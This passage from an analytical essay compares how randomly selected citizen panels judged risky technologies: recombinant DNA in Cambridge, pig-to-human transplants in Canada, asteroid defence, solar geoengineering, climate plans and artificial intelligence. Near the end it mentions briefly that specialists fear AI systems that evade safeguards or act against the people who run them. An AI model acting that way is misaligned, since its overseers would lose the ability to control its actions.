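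The board was therefore more cautious than the NIH, whose guidelines came largely from scientists in the field, and less cautious than the mayor. The board is harder to compare with the council as a whole. Five councillors had voted for a pause for study, which is much weaker than a ban, and four had opposed even a pause. All nine accepted the board's advice after it reported.

### What later experience says about the fear

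The fear of an epidemic now looks exaggerated. Scientists at a P4 laboratory in Fort Detrick, Maryland, tested some of the experiments people had worried about, and the results were reassuring. The NIH relaxed its guidelines so much that Harvard never used its new laboratory as planned. By 1982 laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. Cambridge Day (2026) reports no known public health crisis linked to the research anywhere in the 50 years since the hearings.

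The safety record alone is less reassuring than it seems. If the research had a 6% chance each year of starting an epidemic somewhere, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting through 50 years without one. The safety tests and the discovery that organisms exchange DNA in similar ways in nature are better reasons for confidence.

It is unclear whether the city's safeguards prevented any harm, since places with weaker rules had no epidemic either. On 4 June 1982 a technician at Biogen, a biotechnology company in Cambridge, poured five gallons of genetically altered *E. coli* down a sink. The company said the bacteria were not dangerous, but its president still took water samples from nearby sewers. The accident supports the board's preference for organisms that can do little damage if someone makes a mistake.

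The city also accidentally repealed the safeguards in 1978 when it passed another ordinance, and by the spring of 1979 the biohazards committee had lost too many members to enforce them. The city discovered the repeal only in 1980, when Biogen asked about opening a laboratory. In 1981 it passed a revised ordinance that also covered large-scale production.

Scheffler argues that the rules helped the biotechnology industry by giving it a stable environment. Biogen looked at neighbouring towns but preferred Cambridge, partly because the argument there was over. Another company, the Genetics Institute, gave up on a site in Somerville. That city had no ordinance, and about 200 residents came to a meeting about the project. About 130 companies now hold permits for biological research in Cambridge.

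Vellucci changed his mind too, because the city needed jobs and tax revenue. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled that before a public hearing in 1982, Vellucci privately told him, "I'm going to roast you", but said he wanted the company in Cambridge. A politician's public statements may therefore be a poor guide to how much danger they would accept. This is a problem for comparing a panel's verdict with officials' stated positions, including those in the nuclear cases.

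The board almost entirely missed the danger of bioterrorism. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, says that nearly all of the debate concerned accidental release and that people ignored bioterrorism. Using a weakened strain does not protect against someone who deliberately uses a stronger one. The remit covered containment and accidents, which encouraged this omission.

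A board that considered experiments to make a virus more contagious would face a harder decision than the Cambridge board did. Weakening the virus could defeat the purpose of the experiments, and someone would have to make the altered virus to test whether it was dangerous. The board could still hold long hearings and call technicians as witnesses, as Cambridge did, but it might have no easy safeguard that would let it approve the experiments.

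### Six forums in Canada

Many Canadians die while waiting for an organ, and pigs could in principle supply as many as surgeons need. But pigs carry viruses in their DNA (porcine endogenous retroviruses) and could carry other, unidentified viruses. A patient who caught one might infect other people. Health Canada, the federal health department, therefore funded a consultation on xenotransplantation, the transplanting of living animal cells, tissues or organs into people. Its question was "Should Canada proceed with xenotransplantation and if so, under what conditions?"

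The Canadian Public Health Association's *Animal-to-human transplantation* (2001) describes how an independent advisory group ran the consultation. One of the group's two heads was a heart transplant doctor and the other came from a federation of animal welfare societies. For each of the six forums, the organisers invited 2,500 randomly selected households. A committee then picked about 20 people from those who replied, based on their age, sex, language, occupation and written comments. Because the committee chose the panellists instead of drawing lots, it could have unintentionally introduced a bias. Of the 73 panellists who later filled in a questionnaire, 69% had a degree or college diploma, compared with 38% in a telephone survey of the public.

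The 107 panellists each received a binder of reading material. On the first evening they watched a documentary. The next day they questioned specialists in transplants, infectious disease, law, ethics and animal welfare, as well as a transplant recipient. On the last day they discussed the question among themselves and stated their positions.

### How opinions moved

Across all six forums, 34% of panellists said no in the end, 19% said not now but possibly later, and 46% said yes with conditions. One panellist left early. The organisers did not ask for views on the first evening until the fourth forum, so the full sequence covers only three forums, in Toronto, Quebec City and Yellowknife.

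| Position | First evening | After a day with experts | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, without conditions | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| Yes, with conditions | 50% | 46% | 49% |
| Not now, but possibly later | 7% | 22% | 9% |
| No, never | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| Unsure or no answer | 18% | 5% | 2% |

Total opposition to transplants, counting both "not now" and "never", rose from 27% to 49%, while support fell only from 55% to 49%, or by three or four people. The association calls this a dramatic shift against transplants, but most of the new opposition matches the fall in the number of undecided panellists. The "not now" group grew on the day with the experts, then shrank during the final day's discussion as more panellists said "never".

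Group polarisation should have increased support, since supporters outnumbered opponents two to one at the start. The panellists may have found the arguments about infection persuasive enough to outweigh that advantage. There was no control group, so news coverage of the consultation could also have affected their views.

In the telephone survey, 65% of the 1,519 people interviewed said Canada should proceed with xenotransplantation, 24% said it should not, and 11% were unsure or did not answer. Of all those interviewed, 70% said they knew little about the subject. The interviewers did not mention clinical trials and offered only yes or no as answers, so the 65% figure is not directly comparable with the forums' final positions.

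The questionnaire panellists filled in afterwards is a better comparison because it asked the same yes-or-no question. Of the 73 who answered, 42% said yes and 55% said no, so support was 23 points lower than among the public. Some of this gap existed before the hearings, at least in the three forums with an early vote. A third of the panellists did not return the questionnaire. The published results do not compare the panellists with elected officials.

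### Why the panellists hesitated

In their final statements, 82% of panellists mentioned health risks and 96% mentioned laws or regulations. Of those who answered the questionnaire, 62% thought the risks outweighed the benefits and 21% thought the benefits outweighed the risks. In the telephone survey, 45% thought the benefits were greater and 29% thought the risks were.

Panellists also believed there were other ways to deal with the organ shortage. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated prevention of disease at 9.6, more human donors at 9.4 and mechanical devices at 8.1, but animal transplants at 3.9. Refusing a risky technology is easier when something else might meet the same need. A panellist who doubted that prevention and donation could meet it would have had to weigh a possible epidemic against the deaths of people on the waiting list.

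Supporters set conditions, including strict laws on trials, control of infection, a registry of recipients and monitoring of patients. Some wanted patients to sign a contract with no right to opt out. Volunteers in medical research can normally withdraw, but a patient who stopped having blood tests could endanger others. In the questionnaire, 64% said they would accept lifelong blood tests and possible quarantine if a family member were offered a transplant.

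### The dispute over the result

The advisory group recommended that Canada not proceed with transplants into humans for the time being, but that research without human patients continue. James Wright, a transplant researcher who had spoken at the Halifax forum, attacked the consultation in 2002. He belonged to the expert group behind the government's draft standards for such transplants, so he had a stake in the outcome.

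Wright pointed out that the same votes could support a different conclusion. The advisory group added the 34% who said never to the 19% who said not now, and found a majority against. Wright added the 19% to the 46% who said yes with conditions, and found that about two-thirds accepted the technology in principle. Both sums are correct, but the advisory group's shows what panellists wanted Canada to do at the time, and Wright's shows what they might accept later. The 46% wanted their conditions met first, so almost nobody supported starting trials immediately.

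Wright also thought the remit was too vague, because it covered everything from a whole pig heart to a small capsule of animal cells that relieves pain in a dying patient. A panellist could reasonably reject the heart and accept the capsule. The questionnaire results partly support his view, since panellists rated the acceptability of animal cell transplants at 5.6 out of 10 and that of organ transplants at 4.2.

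His most serious complaint was about the witnesses. The organisers recruited mostly local experts, who varied from city to city, and they approached Wright only three weeks before he spoke. At least 60% of panellists said yes in Saskatoon, Toronto and Yellowknife, but only 12.5% did in Vancouver, which must mean 2 of 16 people. If every panellist had an independent 46% chance of saying yes, at least one of the six forums would produce a result that low only about 3% of the time.

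Wright suspected that better-informed experts made panellists more favourable. Where the transplant or infection specialist belonged to the government's expert group, 57% said yes, compared with 36% elsewhere. But this compares only three forums with three others, and Vancouver accounts for about half the difference. Yellowknife voted yes without such a specialist. Members of the expert group may have persuaded people because they knew more or because they believed in the rules they had helped to write. Organisers could have reduced the problem by sending the same witnesses to every forum, although all six would then have been exposed to any bias those witnesses had.

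He also objected that nobody had given panellists a plain summary of the government's draft standards, even though regulation was one of their main concerns. Some who said "not now" might have changed their minds if they had known how much work the government had already done, though others might have replied that the draft standards were not law.

In a published reply, Adrian Ivinson and Fritz Bach accepted several of these criticisms, including that the question was vague and that some experts may not have been suitable. They argued that both Wright and the association were wrong to treat the forums as a vote. They thought policymakers should use a consultation to learn what informed lay people worry about, then weigh those concerns with everyone else's. Their view fits the evidence fairly well. A few votes could have changed the majority, but panellists on both sides raised health risks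 and regulation. Bach was a paid consultant to Novartis, which had a commercial interest in animal transplants.

### From advice to practice

The forums' advice had no legal force. Under the rules in 2001, a hospital could apply for a trial at any time, and Health Canada would decide whether to authorise it. Jones and Einsiedel later interviewed Canadian regulators about what they had learned from the consultation. In *Institutional policy learning and public consultation*, they note that the effects of such exercises are hard to trace through the policy process, so a regulator's cautious decision after 2001 would not by itself show that the forums had caused it. Australia, which held more conventional consultations in 2002 and 2004, lifted a moratorium on human trials in December 2009.

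Surgeons in Baltimore gave David Bennett a heart from a genetically modified pig in January 2022. He died two months later, and his doctors found that the heart carried a pig virus that earlier screening had missed. The virus is not known to have infected anyone else. American regulators cleared the first formal trials of pig kidneys in 2025. Bennett's case suggests that the Canadian panellists were right to doubt whether screening would catch every virus, but it does not show that an epidemic is likely.

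### Conditions and the people who bear the risk

Panels in both countries said yes with conditions, but some of the Canadian conditions were much harder to meet. Cambridge scientists could meet the board's conditions with a weakened strain, some monitoring and a committee. Canadian panellists wanted to know the level of risk before trials began, while some scientists argued that only small trials could reveal it. A panellist who insists on this condition may in effect be voting no. Organisers could ask panels to say what evidence would meet each condition and who should judge it.

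Both groups also wanted monitoring, which works only if it finds an infection early. Suppose a patient catches a pig virus that causes no symptoms for five years, and the number of carriers doubles every year. If doctors wait for symptoms, there will be 32 carriers by the time they find the virus. An annual blood test would find it when there were at most two. But the test must be for the right virus, and panellists also worried about unknown ones.

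Both technologies could endanger people other than those who stood to benefit most. In Cambridge, scientists had the most to gain from the research, but laboratory workers and neighbours would have been the first exposed to an infection. The board concluded that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify risks to the public unless "an informed citizenry" accepted them. In Canada, a transplant could endanger the patient's family and fellow bus passengers, who, unlike the patient, could not consent to the risk. One group of panellists wrote that the good of society had to come before the good of the individual.

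Neither panel represented everyone an epidemic might reach. When people asked about the danger to Cambridge, a Harvard official replied that an escaped organism would be a problem for the whole world. A local refusal might also just move the work elsewhere. Councillor Barbara Ackermann, who guided the board's proposals through the council, warned that scientists shut out of their laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who expected delays in Cambridge, took some of his gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. Even if Canada forbade animal transplants, a virus could still spread there from a patient treated in Baltimore.

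## Public deliberation on asteroids, solar geoengineering and climate change

The panels in Cambridge and Canada could avoid a danger by refusing a technology. Refusing to act would not stop an asteroid on course for Earth, and some ways of stopping it carry serious risks of their own. A panel that refuses solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, may likewise have to accept more warming.

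### NASA's asteroid forums

In November 2014 NASA sponsored two day-long forums on asteroids, with 98 people in Phoenix and 88 in Boston. Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, who ran the forums, describe them in *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (2015). They advertised for applicants and chose among them to match each state's population, apparently without a lottery, and limited the number of space professionals and enthusiasts. Participants received briefing papers a few days ahead and sat at tables of six to eight with a facilitator. The day began with a planetarium show, where one participant remembers hearing music from *Armageddon*, a film in which a crew blows up an asteroid with a nuclear bomb.

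In one session, participants decided how to respond to an asteroid that might hit the Earth. They had four main options:

- **Civil defence:** governments warn people and prepare for the impact, which does nothing to the asteroid itself.
- **Gravity tractor:** a spacecraft flies beside the asteroid for years or decades, and its slight gravity pulls the asteroid off course.
- **Kinetic impactor:** one or more spacecraft ram the asteroid.
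- **Nuclear blast:** an explosion destroys or deflects it.

According to the briefing, a gravity tractor might not work on asteroids more than 500 metres wide, and nuclear explosives might be the only defence against those over a kilometre. All the participants first considered an asteroid due in four years. Half then considered one that could devastate a continent in 20 years, and the other half considered a "planet-killer". The table gives the share who chose each response. The rows add up to more than 100% because participants could choose several.

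| Threat | Civil defence | Gravity tractor | Kinetic impactor | Nuclear blast | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional, 4 years, 75% chance | 76% | not offered | 67% | 57% | 4% |
| Same, 25% chance | 72% | not offered | 62% | 41% | 6% |
| Same, 75% chance, near North America | 77% | not offered | 63% | 65% | 1% |
| Much larger asteroid, 4 years, 75% chance | 61% | not offered | 42% | 86% | 5% |
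| Continental, 20 years, 50% chance | 43% | 48% | 60% | 73% | 2% |
| Same, 10% chance | 44% | 43% | 49% | 41% | 21% |
| Same, 50% chance, North America | 47% | 36% | 59% | 76% | 1% |
| Planet-killer, 20 years, 10% chance | 40% | 26% | 48% | 70% | 6% |
| Same, 50% chance | 43% | 18% | 44% | 75% | 6% |
| Same, 10% chance, 50 to 100 years | 25% | 40% | 43% | 39% | 15% |

Participants considered both the likelihood and the severity of the impact. When the chance of a continental disaster fell from 50% to 10%, support for a nuclear blast fell from 73% to 41%, and support for doing nothing rose from 2% to 21%. At the same 10% chance, 70% would use a nuclear blast against a planet-killer. People in psychology experiments often respond much less to such differences. These participants may have responded more because they saw the variations one after another, which makes the changes easy to notice.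 Nobody gave the same scenarios to people who chose alone, so we cannot tell from the votes whether discussion helped.

Support for a nuclear blast changed little when the chance of a planet-killing asteroid impact rose from 10% to 50%. This could be reasonable, though it may look like probability neglect. Someone who thinks a 10% chance of a global disaster justifies the strongest available defence has nothing stronger to choose at 50%.

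Support for a nuclear blast fell to 39% when the planet-killer asteroid was 50 to 100 years away. Some participants may have cared less about a distant disaster, but extra time also allows for slower and gentler methods. Support for the gravity tractor rose from 26% to 40%, even though participants had to write it in on the later ballots. Those who chose it seem to have overlooked the warning that it might not work on such a large asteroid. In the longer-term scenarios, the suggestions participants most often added themselves were to study the asteroid further and to develop new technology.

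Many participants disliked the nuclear option for ethical and political reasons and chose it only against the largest threats. Some refused it even then, while others wrote "Nuke it!" Several worried about fallout on Earth, although the explosion would probably happen far away, years before the expected impact. A launch failure with a warhead on board was a more realistic concern.

Tomblin and colleagues think some participants misunderstood probability. They cite, for example, a remark that combining three options would improve the chances because none was certain to work. But the remark is correct as long as the methods do not interfere with one another. If three methods each had a 70% chance of working and failed independently, at least one would work 97% of the time.

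Participants thought less carefully about cost. In a session on finding asteroids, 88% preferred space telescopes, at several hundred million dollars each, to cheaper systems on the ground. Only three of the 27 groups questioned whether there would be enough money or where it would come from. Participants did not have to say what NASA should give up to pay for the telescopes, so the vote does not show how much they would sacrifice for protection. The organisers also did not put these choices to members of Congress, who would have had to find the money.

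### What NASA did with the results

Another session was of more immediate use to NASA, which was planning to move an asteroid, or part of one, into orbit around the moon for astronauts to visit. NASA could either capture a whole asteroid about 10 metres across or take a boulder from a larger one. The boulder was preferred by 76% of participants, partly because they thought that option would teach NASA more about defending the Earth.

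Issues in Science and Technology's *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* interviews people who were involved. Jason Kessler, who ran NASA's programme on asteroid threats, recalls that the forum results were not a formal criterion for the decision, but that NASA's leaders asked for a summary. Lindley Johnson, the agency's planetary defence officer, had expected participants to choose the boulder. He thinks public support for it was "maybe what pushed it over the threshold". NASA cancelled the whole initiative in 2017 and has not repeated the forums. In 2022 it changed a small asteroid's orbit with a kinetic impactor, but no interviewee credits the forums with that mission.

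The scenarios also affected who participants wanted in charge. Before considering them, 35% included private industry among the bodies that should lead the search for asteroids. Only 10% included it among those that should stop the asteroid due in four years. One participant remembers every table rejecting private companies because a company might ask the world how much its survival was worth. But 30% of those who considered the planet-killer still included private industry.

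### American forums on research into solar geoengineering

The best-known method of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection, the spraying of reflective particles into the stratosphere. It could cool the planet much faster than cutting emissions would, but people would have to keep replacing the particles until greenhouse gas levels fell, possibly for centuries, to prevent the suppressed warming from returning. Other proposals include brightening clouds over the ocean by spraying sea salt into them.

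Someone who strongly opposes using solar geoengineering might still want research on it, in case another country tries it or a desperate government turns to it later. Others fear that research will make its use more likely.

In September 2018 the network that had run the asteroid forums held two more in the same cities, on solar geoengineering, with 171 people. *Cooling a Warming Planet?* (Kaplan, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants considered how to carry out and govern research, and did not vote on whether to use the technology. The organisers again selected participants from applicants for diversity.

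Each of the 26 table groups could recommend up to four of six methods for research. All 26 chose "cool infrastructure", such as more reflective roofs and paving, and 23 chose thickening sea ice. Only four chose stratospheric aerosols, the method scientists probably discuss most. Groups picked about three methods on average, so the limit of four was probably not the main reason most groups left aerosols out.

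Participants preferred methods they saw as natural and were wary of adding chemicals to the air. How natural a method seems is a poor guide to its danger. Volcanoes put sulphur into the stratosphere, so a briefing could make doing the same thing deliberately sound either natural or artificial. Reflective roofs seem safe partly because each one has so little effect, and a method that could cool the whole planet would almost inevitably have larger side effects.

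On the scale of research, 15 groups wanted only small field trials, usually combined with computer modelling, and 10 wanted larger programmes. The remaining group chose "no research" but, inconsistently, also chose modelling and small trials. Individual worksheets showed more opposition, with 12% of participants giving at least some support to no research. A joint recommendation can hide a minority like this, which is another reason to publish individual votes.

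Late in the day, groups considered scenarios that might change their plans, such as aerosols becoming cheaper than cutting emissions or China announcing its own research. Thirteen groups suggested changes in response to at least one scenario, but none included those changes in its final plan. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that participants were tired and reluctant to reopen an agreement they had worked hard to reach. The asteroid participants changed their choices much more readily, perhaps because each voted individually and did not have to renegotiate with a group. A panel that writes joint advice on a fast-changing technology may need a separate meeting to consider what would change that advice.

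### A German jury compared with a survey

Between January and March 2018, a German citizens' jury spent three weekends considering two ways of dealing with climate change: releasing aerosols into the stratosphere, and growing crops for energy, then capturing the carbon dioxide released when they are used and storing it underground. Organisers recruited jurors through random telephone calls. Of the 25 who began, 17 attended every weekend and signed the report.

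*Public perceptions of climate engineering* (Merk, Klaus and colleagues, 2019) compared these 17 jurors with 265 people who had read a short text about aerosols in an online survey. Jurors were more opposed to both researching and using aerosols, and more likely to say that nobody should ever use them, however bad climate change became. Differences this large would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. The two groups held similar views on energy crops with carbon storage. In their report, the jurors rejected aerosols except as a last resort in a climate emergency, under strict limits and alongside rigorous cuts in emissions.

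Merk and colleagues conclude that taking part in the jury increased scepticism about aerosols. Their design cannot show this, because the jurors may have been more sceptical before they arrived. The jurors were 59 years old on average, compared with 45 for survey respondents, and 43% had already heard of aerosol injection, compared with 17% of respondents. They had volunteered to spend three weekends discussing climate change, and Merk and colleagues describe the jury as "by no means representative". The eight people who left early may have had different views from those who stayed. The comparison also seems to leave out the 31% of survey respondents who answered "don't know" about using aerosols.

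The organisers first surveyed the jurors at the end of the opening weekend, after scientists had briefed them. A survey before the briefing would have shown whether it changed their minds. To test the effect of the whole process, the organisers could have found 50 willing people, randomly chosen 25 for the jury, and given the other 25 only the questionnaires.

The two surveys of the jurors show that their views on aerosols diverged. Eight jurors wrote the report's section on energy crops and nine wrote the section on aerosols. The two groups had rated aerosols about equally after the first weekend. By the end, all nine in the aerosol group favoured research on them, while most of the other eight opposed it. Both groups strongly opposed using aerosols, but the aerosol group was more reluctant to rule them out forever. Jurors chose which section to write, so the groups may have differed in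 ways the survey missed. Still, a jury's advice on research may depend on how organisers divide the work.

Members of this jury said they had become more willing to cut emissions after discussing geoengineering. Supporters of emissions cuts sometimes worry that even discussing it will make people less willing.

In the study's second survey, 399 people recruited through Facebook read a made-up statement about aerosols, attributed to a politician, a scientist or a citizens' jury. Their average uncertainty about their own opinion fell from 41 to 34 on a scale from 1 to 101. Neither the supposed source nor the position the statement took made a clear difference. People can therefore become surer of a view without learning much about the subject, so jurors' final confidence is weak evidence that they have judged well.

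### Britain's dialogue of autumn 2025

The most recent of these exercises was in Britain, where 52 people spent more than 17 hours on solar geoengineering in September and October 2025. *Solar radiation modification* (2026), by Hopkins Van Mil, the company that ran the dialogue, describes four workshops with 19 specialists in climate science, ethics, geopolitics and governance. The Sortition Foundation used a lottery with quotas to select participants from people who had volunteered for earlier panels but not been chosen. The quotas covered attitudes to climate change as well as the usual traits, and two participants called themselves climate sceptics.

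The Natural Environment Research Council, a public funder of science, commissioned the dialogue after committing £10.5 million to computer modelling of solar geoengineering. It therefore had an interest in finding public support for such research. An oversight group with members from universities, campaign groups and government helped design the process, and an independent evaluator observed it.

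Most participants had never heard of solar geoengineering, and some first thought it sounded like science fiction. By the end, many strongly supported research, particularly modelling, if it followed ethical rules. They disagreed about outdoor experiments. Some thought models were too simple and wanted small, controlled trials, while others feared that a trial could do harm beyond the country that approved it. Participants were much less willing to support large experiments or actual use. Many would accept use only as a last resort, but few ruled it out completely. Hopkins Van Mil gives no vote counts, so we can't tell how many people held each view.

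Participants agreed on six principles for research:

- It should do no harm to people or the environment.
- It should not distract from reducing emissions.
- Countries should collaborate on it and govern it fairly.
- The public should be informed and have a say.
- It should serve the public good and future generations.
- Researchers should be transparent and accountable.

Participants could not agree on whether to ban private companies from doing research for profit. They also struggled to define "do no harm". Some treated it as an absolute limit, but others asked whether it ruled out all risk or allowed a small one, given that continued warming would also kill people.

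Participants wanted countries to agree on a system of global governance before anyone used solar geoengineering, though many believed countries never would. Like some of the Canadian conditions for animal transplants, this condition may amount to a rejection. It also conflicts with keeping the technology as a last resort, because a climate emergency could arrive before any agreement. Organisers could have asked participants what should happen in that case.

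The three exercises gave different answers on research and use.

| Panel | Research | Use |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | Nearly all groups in favour, most preferring small projects | No vote |
| Germany, 2018 | Aerosol writers all in favour; most of the others opposed | Strongly opposed, except as a last resort |
| Britain, 2025 | Broad support for modelling; divided on outdoor trials | Limited support; a last resort for many |

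The British participants ended up close to the position of their government, which funds research into solar geoengineering but has no plans to use it. Some were more cautious than the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another public funder, whose £56.8 million programme allows small outdoor experiments. Others wanted such experiments to move faster. The dialogue therefore provides little evidence that informed citizens are more cautious than officials about geoengineering.

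### Climate assemblies and government plans

Climate change allows a more systematic comparison because many European countries have both a citizens' assembly report and an official climate plan. In *Citizens call for sufficiency and regulation*, Lage, Thema and colleagues (2023) analysed the recommendations of eleven assemblies, ten national and one EU-wide. They then compared the recommendations from eight countries with those countries' National Energy and Climate Plans, in which EU governments set out what they intend to do by 2030.

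The researchers wanted to know how often each document relied on "sufficiency", by which they mean lowering consumption and production by changing how people live rather than through cleaner or more efficient technology. One researcher read each assembly's documents and classified every recommendation for limiting climate change as a sufficiency measure or not. A second checked the entries in the sufficiency database against the source, and the two settled any disagreements.

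Their definition of sufficiency is broad. It includes measures that clearly reduce consumption, such as planning towns so that people travel shorter distances or making appliances last longer. It also includes substitution, such as encouraging people to eat less meat and more plants or to take trains instead of driving, even though they may travel just as far. Measures that combine sufficiency with another strategy, such as investment in faster electric railways, could also count.

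Of the 860 recommendations from all eleven assemblies, 332 (39%) involved sufficiency. The comparison with governments covers only the eight countries that had both documents.

| | Assemblies | National plans |
|---|---|---|
| Climate measures | 596 | 812 |
| Sufficiency measures | 240 | 66 |
| Share | 40% | 8% |

The assemblies' share ranged from 13% in Denmark to 63% in Luxembourg, and in each country it was three to six times the government's. Assemblies also relied more on rules and bans, which made up 34% of the policy tools for their sufficiency measures, compared with 11% in the national plans. On average, 93% of members approved each sufficiency measure, but this is less impressive than it seems because the figure covers only adopted measures, and at least two of the assemblies worked by consensus.

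Lage and colleagues conclude that citizens see such measures as legitimate and that a lack of public consent is not the main obstacle to them. The figures offer some support for this, but they do not show that assemblies are more cautious than governments about climate change.

### Different tasks and different costs

Most of the other assemblies, like the British one on net zero, had a remit that encouraged strong measures. France's members had to find ways to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level, and Austria's had to plan for climate neutrality by 2040. But the national plans are also meant to cut emissions, so the goal alone does not explain why assemblies chose different kinds of measures from those in the plans.

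This is partly because governments fill in an EU template that encourages them to list technical measures. The template has sections on subjects such as renewable energy, efficiency and energy security, but none on reducing consumption. However, sufficiency measures are also very rare in governments' long-term strategies, which look ahead to 2050 and have a much wider scope, so the template cannot be the whole explanation.

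Assemblies may also concentrate on what existing policy leaves out. Suppose a government plan contains 92 technical measures and 8 sufficiency measures. An assembly approves the entire plan and suggests ten additions, 4 of which involve sufficiency. Sufficiency then makes up 40% of the assembly's proposals and 8% of the government's, even though the two do not disagree. This can explain only part of the gap in the real data, because the assemblies also proposed more sufficiency measures in absolute terms, 240 to 66. Even those totals depend on how finely each document divides its proposals, since a list of five railway lines could count five times while a general call for better public transport counts once.

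Assembly members do not have to carry out their recommendations, so they need not balance a budget, negotiate with a coalition partner or answer to workers whose factory closes. Lage and colleagues note that members also have less time and expertise to examine side effects. But members would have to live with the results, since a tax on frequent flying or a ban on certain products would apply to them too.

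This freedom from responsibility is hard to separate from the freedom that supporters of assemblies value. Ministers may avoid limits on consumption because industries lobby against them and voters punish ministers who impose them, which would mean politicians are discounting prevention. Ministers may also avoid these limits because they have noticed a real drawback that the assembly missed, which would produce the same gap between ministers and the assembly.

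Self-selection may also contribute. Members of another Luxembourg climate assembly in 2022 were much more likely than the public to put the environment ahead of jobs. In France, however, a survey found that most of the public supported most of the assembly's measures, even though people distrusted the assembly. The difference there may have been mainly between the government and the public, with deliberation adding little.

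A fairer test would give civil servants and an assembly the same list of measures, emissions target and budget. Finland's assembly came closest, because its members commented on measures a ministry had already drafted, but no group of officials did the same exercise under the same conditions.

### Is consuming less more cautious?

The share of sufficiency measures in a plan does not determine how much climate risk remains under it. Suppose an assembly's plan would cut emissions by 30% because people would fly less and eat less meat, while a government's plan would cut them by 40% with wind turbines and heat pumps. The government's plan would limit warming more, even if none of its measures reduces consumption. Lage and colleagues counted measures but did not estimate how much each would cut emissions, so their results cannot show which plans would reduce climate risk more.

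Sufficiency could still be the more cautious strategy if technology disappoints. The government's plan may fail if the heat pumps arrive ten years late, while people can drive less without waiting for an invention. Sufficiency also avoids the side effects of interventions such as stratospheric aerosols. The assemblies had broad remits but did not mainly turn to geoengineering. But changes in behaviour can fail as well, for example if voters elect a government that repeals the rules. To compare the two approaches, researchers would need to estimate how far each would reduce emissions and how badly it could fall short.

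## What randomly selected panels have said about artificial intelligence

Since 2022, randomly selected people in several countries have met to consider artificial intelligence. They mostly discussed everyday harms, such as an unfair parole decision or a chatbot that stores private conversations. They generally accepted AI as long as people stayed in charge of it, and several groups viewed it more favorably after learning more. No panel is known to have voted on whether to accept a small chance of human extinction.

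### Norway's poll on AI in public services

The best evidence on how deliberation changes opinions of AI comes from Norway. In June and September 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, researchers held two deliberative polls on three ways the government might use AI: to help decide which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, where to settle refugees, and which prisoners to release on parole. *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) compared 118 participants with a control group of 89.

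Participants read briefing material and talked in randomly assigned small groups. Each group voted on which questions to send to the experts, and a moderator asked the most popular ones. Before and after the deliberation, participants and controls rated their support for each use from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as neutral.

| Use of AI | Participants before | Participants after | Controls before | Controls after |
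|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inviting people on sick leave to a meeting | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Settling refugees | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Granting parole | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Participants' support rose by about 0.9 points for each use, while the control group's hardly changed. Participants were slightly opposed to using AI for parole at the start and slightly in favour at the end. Group polarisation would have made them more opposed, so it cannot explain this change. The briefing and the experts' answers are more likely causes, although the design does not separate their effects from those of the discussion.

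The researchers invited 24,001 people, and fewer than 1% joined either group. Of those who joined, 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone invited. Weighting the answers by age, sex and county barely changed the results. The weights do not correct for education, though, and less educated Norwegians might have reacted differently.

The participants became less cautious about AI, and ended up less cautious than the control group. The poll did not compare them with ministers. It also did not cover extinction, loss of control or mass-casualty misuse, and none of the three uses it did cover could plausibly cause a catastrophe. A bad parole decision, for example, can keep one person in prison unfairly or release someone who goes on to hurt somebody.

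### Forums on chatbots and AI agents

Meta, which owns Facebook, has worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on several larger polls. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers one from October 2023 with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants considered which sources chatbots should draw on, whether chatbots should use past conversations, and whether people should be allowed to use them for romantic relationships. Each country had a control group. Views of AI became more positive, and the views of users and non-users moved closer together, according to Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab.

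About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part in an October 2024 forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. About 1,000 others served as controls. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in several countries saw much more benefit in AI afterwards. They became less likely to see agents that act on their own initiative as intrusive, and more likely to think that agents make people creative.

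Participants still wanted safeguards. They preferred to choose what an agent remembered about them, and they were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without showing what they were doing. So people can come to like a technology more without wanting fewer rules for it. Participants still struggled to understand more technical matters, including why AI systems sometimes state false information as fact.

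In November 2025 the lab held a similar forum with 503 people in the United States and India. Its industry partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or left them in control, for example by asking for approval before completing an action. The lab's announcement gives no percentages and mentions no control group, so this is weaker evidence than the Norwegian poll. Stanford and Meta have also polled 550 people in the same two countries about wearable AI devices, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*.

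The partner companies build or use AI, so they had an interest in the answers. Academics and non-profit groups checked the 2025 briefing for balance, which offers some protection against slanted facts but less against a narrow scope. The forum asked how companies should develop and deploy agents, so participants who thought companies should stop developing them would have had little chance to say so. Meta may also have gained more than advice from its own forum, since the share of participants in Turkey who had used AI rose from nearly 70% before the 2024 forum to 84% afterwards.

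Both agent forums dealt with control only in an everyday sense, such as requiring an agent to ask before it pays a bill. That safeguard works only if the agent actually asks. Specialists who worry about losing control of AI have in mind a system that evades such checks or acts against the people who run it. The forums' published topics do not include this kind of loss of control, extinction, or mass-casualty misuse.

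### The poll on Colorado's AI law

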